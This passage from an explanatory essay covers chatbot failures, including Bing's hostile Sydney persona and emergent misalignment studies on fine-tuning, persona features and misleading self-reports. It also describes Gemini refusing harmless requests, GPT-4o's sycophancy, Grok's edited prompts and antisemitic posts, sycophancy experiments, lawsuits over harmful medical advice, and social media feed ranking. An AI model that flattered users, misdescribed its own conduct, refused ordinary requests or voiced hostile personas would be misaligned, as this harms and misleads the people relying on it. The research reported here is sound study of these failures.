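Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on programming examples in which the assistant's code contained security flaws, then asked the models general questions unrelated to code. The models now gave toxic answers, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces bad conduct across many subjects.

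*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not appear after training on secure code. It also did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. What the context implied about the assistant writing the code also mattered, as one would expect from the persona account.

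In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and control versions on good advice in the same fields. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another model judged the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned. No control model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

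Researchers have also looked for the character inside the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. OpenAI's researchers found that artificially strengthening one feature in GPT-4o was especially effective at making the model more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the pretraining text, quotes from morally questionable characters activated this feature most strongly. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

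Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in their open models. When they strengthened one of these features in a well-behaved model, as many as 62% of its answers became misaligned. A similar adjustment in the opposite direction reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

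Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. So an excess of stories about evil robots in the training data is too simple an explanation for the behaviour of Bing's chatbot. Such stories may supply the character, but something else, perhaps the format of the training dialogues, has to connect that character with the assistant's own replies.

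Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average of the training examples. After training, prompts farther from that average received less evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For models without the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07. Changing the format of the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping their content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. They argue that a model that had simply become evil would not be so sensitive to how closely a question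 resembled its training data.

For comparison, untrained models instructed to act evil showed an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and evilness. That average combines very different results, including −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. The scores also come from an AI judge whose ratings correlated at only about 0.6 with a human's. Even so, the result is strong evidence that emergent misalignment spreads unevenly and that the training data has a large influence on where it spreads.

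The persona account of Bing attributes its behaviour mostly to the text in front of the model, not to harmful fine-tuning. Li and colleagues could make models misbehave with text alone. When they placed eight examples of evil answers before a question, the replies had an average evil score of 17 out of 100, compared with 28 after harmful fine-tuning and 50 with a system prompt instructing the model to be evil. A long hostile conversation might work in a similar way to those eight examples. The fine-tuning experiments support the persona account only by analogy, because there is no public evidence that Microsoft's training dialogues contained a narrow fault of this kind.

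Weckauff and colleagues trained six versions of one model, each on a different harmful dataset, and asked each version whether the description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system suited it better. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet the insecure-code version gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65% of the test questions, and the other two did so for more than 90%. A model's description of itself can therefore be badly wrong about its conduct, and the Bing chatbot's statement that it wanted to be free is poor evidence of what produced its other replies.

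### Sydney in later models

In February 2023 Branwen predicted that articles and screenshots about Sydney would end up in training data, and that later models would be able to reproduce the character. By 2024 he was reporting that people had found Sydney-like personas in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Microsoft's Copilot and the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He considered the Llama samples the most striking, though they are the least surprising, because a base model can imitate any character that appears often enough in its data. Users picked the samples they found interesting, so we can't tell from these reports how often the character appears unprompted.

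In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked models from five companies to write children's fables about pairs of animals, many with a hidden message about humans and AI. Each model wrote with an empty system prompt, with the leaked Bing instructions, and with only the sentence "You are Sydney". The study planned for 4,536 texts from 12 models, although the paper lists only 11. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests made with the Bing instructions, but it played Sydney without restriction when given only the name. Claude 4.5 Sonnet responded to the Bing instructions by stating that it was Claude, then wrote the fable anyway.

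The best evidence that recent models resemble the original chatbot is their style. Given only the name Sydney, they wrote fables that repeat phrases almost word for word, as the original did. Milička and Bednářová give an example from Claude 4.5 Sonnet but do not count how often such phrases occur in each group of texts. They also do not measure hostility, which a fairy tale about a turtle and a hedgehog is unlikely to show. The corpus makes it plausible that models have learned something of Sydney's voice from text about it, but it doesn't show that they have learned to make threats.

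Even if a later model imitated Bing's chatbot perfectly, that would be little evidence of why the original behaved as it did, because the original could not have learned its manner from reports that did not yet exist. Later models can show that a system can learn a character from text about another AI system, which the persona account requires.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations fit together, though model size adds the least to the combined account. A model with little or no RLHF would have readily adopted whatever character the text suggested. Microsoft's instructions, users' questions and search results could each have suggested a hostile one, and each hostile reply would have made another more likely. On this view, Microsoft's remarks about length and tone describe how the trouble grew within a conversation. This combined account is the most plausible one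 available, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much each part contributed.

Parakhin's tagging problem is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. If the model was hostile because it was predicting the user's next message, correcting the tags should have been enough to stop the hostility, and neither RLHF nor the persona would matter much. Hubinger's conjecture also competes with Branwen's, since it implies that the failures are hard to train away, whereas Branwen thought Microsoft had skipped the training that would have fixed them.

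Microsoft and OpenAI may still hold records that could settle some of this.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Training history of the launch model | Whether it had RLHF before 7 February 2023, and how much |
| Dialogues used for fine-tuning | Whether the model had learned from quarrelsome or romantic examples |
| Complete system prompt, with any sample exchanges | How far the instructions suggested the character |
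| Conversation logs, with search results and tags | Whether hostility followed long sessions, rude users, searches about Bing or tagging errors |

The model itself would be the most useful record. With the original weights, researchers could replay the *Avatar* argument hundreds of times and test one change at a time, such as correcting the tags, switching off the search, or removing the name Sydney from the instructions. Outsiders cannot do this with the GPT-4 that OpenAI later offered to developers. Milička and Bednářová point out that the versions that ran Sydney are no longer available, and probably never were available to outsiders.

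## What did later chatbot failures show about small changes to a running system?

Microsoft and OpenAI never fully explained the behaviour of Bing's chatbot, but Google, OpenAI and xAI each published a cause when their own chatbots misbehaved in 2024 and 2025. Each company blamed a change that someone inside it had made to shape the chatbot's behaviour. Outsiders can therefore compare the intended effect with what happened, although they have to rely largely on the company's own account.

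### Tay, a precedent from 2016

Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, went wrong without any such adjustment. Microsoft put it on Twitter in March 2016, where it imitated a young, good-natured American woman. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it was parroting racist and political messages within hours and eventually generating its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Anyone could tell Tay to repeat what they had just typed, and Neowin reported that people then shared the tweets widely without mentioning this.

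A tweet that Tay merely repeated shows that Microsoft had given strangers a way to publish almost anything under its chatbot's name, but it isn't evidence of what the system had learned. Microsoft took Tay offline, and Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March.

### Gemini's historical images

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. It tuned the feature to show people around the world a range of faces when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog. The feature also produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and some users found that it apparently refused to draw white people at all, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

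In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

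The historical images appeared because Google's tuning lacked an exception for historical subjects. A human illustrator told to draw a varied range of people would not need a separate instruction about Vikings. Google did know what it wanted, since Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should certainly get one. The refusals are harder to understand because he did not explain what had made the model more cautious. He also did not say whether "tuning" meant further training or text added to users' requests.

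SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that users began noticing faults shortly after the launch. Google switched off images of people on 22 February (Android Central, *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*), about three weeks after the feature appeared. That stopped the bad images but did not correct the tuning, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google had apparently built the tuning in from the start, so this case shows how one added rule can misfire but is weaker evidence about updates to a working system.

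### How flattery got through OpenAI's checks

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, is a clearer example of a working system that an update made worse. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it wanted the default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Because the user requested the affirmations, the reply is better evidence of excessive compliance than of spontaneous flattery.

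OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

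Harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while a second signal, from users' ratings, scores the frank answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. Two separate changes each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to the users' ratings.

| Changes made | Weight on primary signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
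|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one alone | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so an engineer who tested them separately would see no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.04. Even a small difference can have a large effect on behaviour after enough training. The real update was more complicated because it involved memory and fresh data, which are not reward signals.

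OpenAI ran the combined model on its standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these sets measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, so they were poorly suited to a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

OpenAI judged the trial with a small number of real users by side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it had just added to the training signal. A model trained on users' approval is likely to do well when tested for approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI later conceded that the trial lacked the signals needed to reveal the problem.

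OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They had doubts about this model's tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

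OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and by about Tuesday it had restored the previous version for everyone. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

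Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage. The second is unusually detailed, but OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and has not published tests that remove one change at a time. The timing is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it is less certain how much users' clicks contributed compared with the other changes.

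### Grok's changed instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a false claim about South Africa, in answer to unrelated questions. According to Philstar (2025), Grok replied briefly to a question about how many times HBO had changed its name, then turned to the supposed genocide. It did the same when asked about a baseball player's salary.

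xAI traced this to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Someone had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, xAI added in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The behaviour stopped within a few hours, though Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company reversed the change. It also promised constant monitoring, tighter control over who could edit the prompt, and publication of the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub.

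The technical part of this account is credible. A model instructed to address the topic might well bring it up when asked about a baseball salary, which would be unlikely if it had only absorbed a prejudice in training. The behaviour also started and ended abruptly, which fits an edit to a text file. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the subject. Chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but this one is slightly better evidence than most because the model receives the system prompt as part of its input.

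The claim that nobody in charge had approved the change is harder to assess. VentureBeat found xAI imprecise about who was responsible, and Philstar pointed out that Musk had accused South African leaders of pushing for genocide. According to PolitiFact, users had discovered in February that someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The company also blamed the May edit for a reply doubting the Holocaust's death toll, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, although an instruction about South Africa would not obviously produce that reply.

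The July episode began with deliberate changes by xAI. On 4 July, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Over that holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By the morning of 8 July, users were complaining of a shift to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok was also praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

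xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a separate accident. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. They were live for 16 hours before the company disabled Grok's replies on X. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, so detection took less than half a day. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

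xAI tested different versions of the instructions and blamed three passages, which Willison reproduces. In them, xAI told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response", and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that the instruction about tone made Grok continue any hate speech already in a thread, and that trying to be engaging could override Grok's "core values". Most of this wording looks harmless, and Grok might have replied politely in a polite thread. As with Tay, hostile users could set the style of a chatbot that posted in public.

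Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. These explanations are compatible, since an instruction may bring out material the model learned in training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar argument in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But if the training data was the main cause, deleting three passages would leave most of the problem in place.

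Another reason for doubt is that the deliberate edits pointed in the same direction as the accidental ones. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed Grok 3's permission to be politically incorrect, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. It had little reason to do this if it thought the old passages were solely responsible. Yet similar wording appeared in the prompt for the next model, Grok 4. New York Times tests found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so even deliberate steering worked unevenly.

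The discarded instructions probably triggered the worst 16 hours in a system that xAI was already pushing in the same direction. Without xAI's test results, outsiders cannot determine how much the instructions and that earlier push each contributed.

Some of the damage remained after xAI had fixed the prompt. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and answered with that. Bing's chatbot had similarly read reports of its own conduct. xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison quotes the added line, which required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from Grok's past statements.

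### Why public failures end sooner

| Failure | Time to detection | Time to removal | Immediate remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, 2024 | Within three weeks of launch | About three weeks | Google switched off images of people |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About three days | About five days | OpenAI edited the prompt, then restored the old version |
| Grok, May 2025 | A few hours | A few hours | xAI reversed the edit |
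| Grok, July 2025 | Less than half a day | 16 hours | xAI disabled replies and removed old instructions |

These are only four cases, but Grok's failures were corrected fastest, and its output was the most public. Anyone on X could see its replies and mock them. Prompt edits are also quicker to undo than training. Flattery usually appears in a private conversation with someone who may enjoy it, so a company that relies on complaints will hear less about it. The flattery in the April update was obvious enough to attract ridicule, but research published since then suggests that a milder form is common in chatbots still in use.

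### What experiments show about sycophancy

In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

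endorsement rate = endorsing replies / (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people, who endorsed it 39% of the time. In all of the Reddit posts, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder described one example in which a person had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

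The endorsement rate for the harmful statements was 47%, but the formula leaves out replies that neither endorse nor disapprove. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so explicit endorsements were probably around a tenth of all replies. The human rate of zero on the Reddit posts also results from how the researchers chose the posts. Even so, the models' errors heavily favoured the user, and a check against other human judges supported the finding.

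The same team then measured how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the endorsing and critical conditions on a seven-point scale.

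| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as AI-generated made a significant difference to these judgements.

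The design's main weakness is its lack of a neutral condition. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, so the experiments compared endorsing replies with critical ones. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. The experiments also measured feelings and intentions shortly after a single exchange, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

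Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. This helps explain OpenAI's mistake, because a trial that measures approval and repeated use can make a more sycophantic model look better than an honest one.

A company can also make a model more sycophantic while trying only to change its manner. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, then fine-tuned five models on the results, including GPT-4o itself and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, reassurance and informal language, and required every factual detail to stay the same. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models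 to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. The warmer versions' error rates were higher on all four, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

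Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before the training. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The instructions for writing the warm replies included validating users' feelings, and a model might generalise from validating feelings to validating beliefs. As in the experiments on emergent misalignment, a narrow change in training affected behaviour well outside its apparent subject.

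Ordinary tests would mostly have missed the warm models' loss of accuracy. Apart from the smallest model, they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals. Putting the same instructions in a system prompt, without retraining, produced a weaker and less consistent loss of accuracy, though in one model the loss still reached 14 points when users stated a false belief.

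The two studies' findings on tone are compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not change how people judged their own conduct when the substance of the reply stayed the same, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth changed the substance. Neither study measures how often this happens in commercial chatbots now. Companies may use more elaborate training than the Oxford team did, and GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, dates from 2024.

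### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

Several families have sued over harm that they believe a chatbot helped to cause. Business Standard reports no ruling on liability in any of these cases. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide at 16. They claim that ChatGPT in effect endorsed his suicidal thoughts and failed to respond properly as the conversation moved towards self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility.

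The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Wan had severe epilepsy and died of complications in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her medication and hide the plan from her doctors, and that it dismissed potentially serious symptoms. OpenAI called the situation "heartbreaking" and said that the case involves an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who survived a pulmonary embolism, made a related claim in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him false advice about his symptoms and discouraged him from seeking care. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional medical care.

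Research on sycophancy makes it plausible that a chatbot would reassure someone who needed to hear an objection. It cannot show that this happened to Raine or Wan, or that either would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. Complete conversation logs could establish what ChatGPT wrote, but determining whether its answers caused the deaths would also require evidence about each person's health, circumstances and other sources of advice. Courts must also decide whether to treat ChatGPT as a product that can be defective or as a service that provides information.

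## What were social media feeds built to do, and what did they promote?

Social media companies have already defended the design of their products before juries, as OpenAI may have to. In March 2026 one jury found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and another found against both Meta and Google's YouTube. The verdicts complicate a common argument about AI risk, which cites feeds as software that was optimized for a badly chosen target and did something its makers never wanted. If the makers wanted people to keep scrolling, the software worked as planned. How well feeds support the argument depends on how they choose posts and on what the companies knew when they changed the method.

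### How a feed is ranked

The software behind a feed is a recommender system, which selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticised the Bing launch, explains how these systems work in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He relied on research papers, the companies' descriptions and internal Facebook documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen.

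When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. When Narayanan was writing, Facebook still drew most of its candidates from a user's friends and the pages they followed, while YouTube could pick almost any video on the site.

A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate post, for example by liking it, commenting on it, sharing it or continuing to watch. It bases the prediction on how similar users responded to similar posts. Age, language and location help when someone has just joined, but past behaviour soon matters far more because there is so much of it. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to over half a million videos.

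Next, the system combines the predictions into one score for each post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Each post's score is a weighted sum over every type of action that counts. On Facebook, employees set the weight for each type by hand. The system then sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments, for example to stop one friend who posts a lot from filling the whole feed.

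In an example with invented probabilities, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.10 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.16 |
| B: a complaint about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.04 + 30 × 0.010 = 0.34 |

The user is less than half as likely to like post B as post A, but post B ranks first because the user is five times as likely to comment on it. An angry comment counts as much as a friendly one. If both actions had a weight of 1, post A would score 0.102 and post B 0.050, so post B ranks first only because comments have a higher weight than likes. Real probabilities are usually lower than these, since people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms.

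Companies rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, comments and viewing time, because they can measure it immediately for every post. They may care more about advertising revenue, or about whether people are glad they use the app, but they cannot trace either back to a single post. Engineers therefore knowingly use engagement as a proxy.

Even a simple proxy, such as clicks, can promote things that hardly anyone wants. Narayanan gives the example of online ads that show earwax or toenail fungus. People click on ads so rarely that a picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it, perhaps out of morbid curiosity. The system doesn't measure the disgust felt by the other 999.

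### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clickbait thumbnails (the small pictures that advertise a video), including sexualised ones, spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking videos by expected watch time, which is how long the system predicts a user will watch a video, counting zero if the user doesn't click.

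Once videos were ranked by expected watch time instead of clicks, a thumbnail alone was no longer enough to get a video to the top. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of users click on a video with a misleading thumbnail and watch for half a minute on average, while 8% click on an honestly labelled video and watch for six minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first. Ranking by watch time puts the honest one first, because its expected watch time is 0.08 × 6 = 0.48 minutes, compared with 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 minutes for the misleading one.

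Watch time still measured only behaviour. YouTube also had surveys and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but its researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views because they had orders of magnitude more data on those. Narayanan objects that such data mostly records impulses. A person may swipe past a doctor's reminder to get a flu jab, then linger on an angry video they enjoy in the moment and regret afterwards.

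Other measures of viewing also have side effects. TikTok appears to strongly favour videos that people watch to the end. Videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform after the company lifted its limit on length, and Narayanan suspects this is because short videos are easier to finish.

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples included videos that promoted phony miracle cures or claimed that the Earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them. YouTube still used watch time as its target, but the new limit suggests that ranking by watch time had not kept such videos out of its recommendations.

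The effect of showing something to fewer people is hard to predict. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading from person to person, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees the post hardly changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. YouTube depends much less on sharing between users, so these figures don't apply to it. The simulation shows how an engineer could test a mild penalty, see almost no effect, and then find that a slightly stronger one almost removes a post from view.

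### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which used no machine learning. The formula multiplied a hand-coded estimate of how close the user was to the person posting by a weight for the type of post, with photos counting for more than text. It also favoured newer posts. Machine learning soon replaced most of these rules.

In 2018 Facebook introduced a target called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its stated aim was to show people less from media companies and brands and more from friends and family. The system predicted the probability of each type of interaction, multiplied it by a weight, added up the results, and adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the person posting. A reshare, in which a user passes a post on to others, counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook put comments in the same category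 as reshares.

In 2019 Facebook found that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and many other kinds of harmful content. Posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach, a central point of Haugen's later testimony. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the 2018 weights were responsible, because shocking claims might spread well on any network where users can share posts. But a formula that gives a reshare 30 times the weight of a like would plainly help them. Facebook's engineers seem to have thought so too, since they cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020.

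They kept the weight for comments high. The table shows how that could affect a third invented post, a shocking rumour, assuming a comment keeps its weight of 30.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score with reshares at 30 | Score with reshares at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B: complaint about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
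| C: shocking rumour | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.39 | 0.105 |

With the lower weight, the rumour drops from first place to last, and the complaint moves to first. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that the fix backfired in this way, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. A former social media producer at Fox News has said that the channel posted such material to "elicit a lot of comments". But few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020, so outsiders cannot check whether divisive posts gained from the change.

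Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model on their answers. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be "bad for the world", so the company wanted to rank bad posts lower. The first successful version of the model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. Facebook used a weaker version instead.

A draft report on social media by the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol lists dozens of narrower measures that Facebook took around the 2020 election to reduce the reach of particular content, users or groups. These measures left the main formula in place. Narayanan attributes this partly to a belief among engineers that they should stay neutral about content and could learn what users wanted from the data. An engineer who believes this has no reason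 to decide that a family photo should rank above an argument, and few controls for making that happen.

### Three degrees of intent

Some companies don't foresee the harm their products do, some learn of it and carry on, and some build a feature to produce the behaviour that critics object to. The history of social media feeds includes all three, sometimes within the same product.

Facebook probably did not foresee that its 2018 formula would favour outrage. The adjustment for closeness is evidence that the company meant its stated aim and was not just doing public relations. If Facebook had wanted only engagement, the model could have learned from users' behaviour how much they preferred their friends' posts. Adding a bonus by hand made sense only if the company was willing to give up some engagement in the short term. Still, Facebook could have anticipated the problem, since publishers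 already knew that divisive posts drew comments.

The usual way of testing changes also made some harms hard to see. A company gives a change to a random sample of users and compares them with everyone else. This works well for measuring whether people open the app more often next week, but it can miss slow effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over the course of a year. Even a long trial would miss some effects, such as political debate becoming nastier for everyone, because the comparison group would be affected too.

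Facebook's weaker "bad for the world" model is different because the company had measured the problem and had a stronger remedy that worked. It knowingly chose to show people more objectionable posts than it had to because it was concerned about how often they opened the app. People might open the app less for more than one reason, including the loss of posts that some of them valued, so the choice was not necessarily cynical.

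Autoplay starts the next video without a click, and infinite scroll removes the end of the page. Both are clearly meant to prolong use by removing the moments when people might decide to stop. The industry calls this "frictionless design", and Narayanan describes its reliance on automatic decisions as "entirely intentional". He contrasts this with ranking. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but their expertise goes into the design of the apps. The ranking model is built with almost no human insight about what hooks people and finds its patterns in the data. So a company can deliberately design an endless page without planning which posts will appear on it.

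### What the juries decided in March 2026

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that she became addicted, which worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which they said were meant to "hook" young users. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial, so only Meta and YouTube faced the jury.

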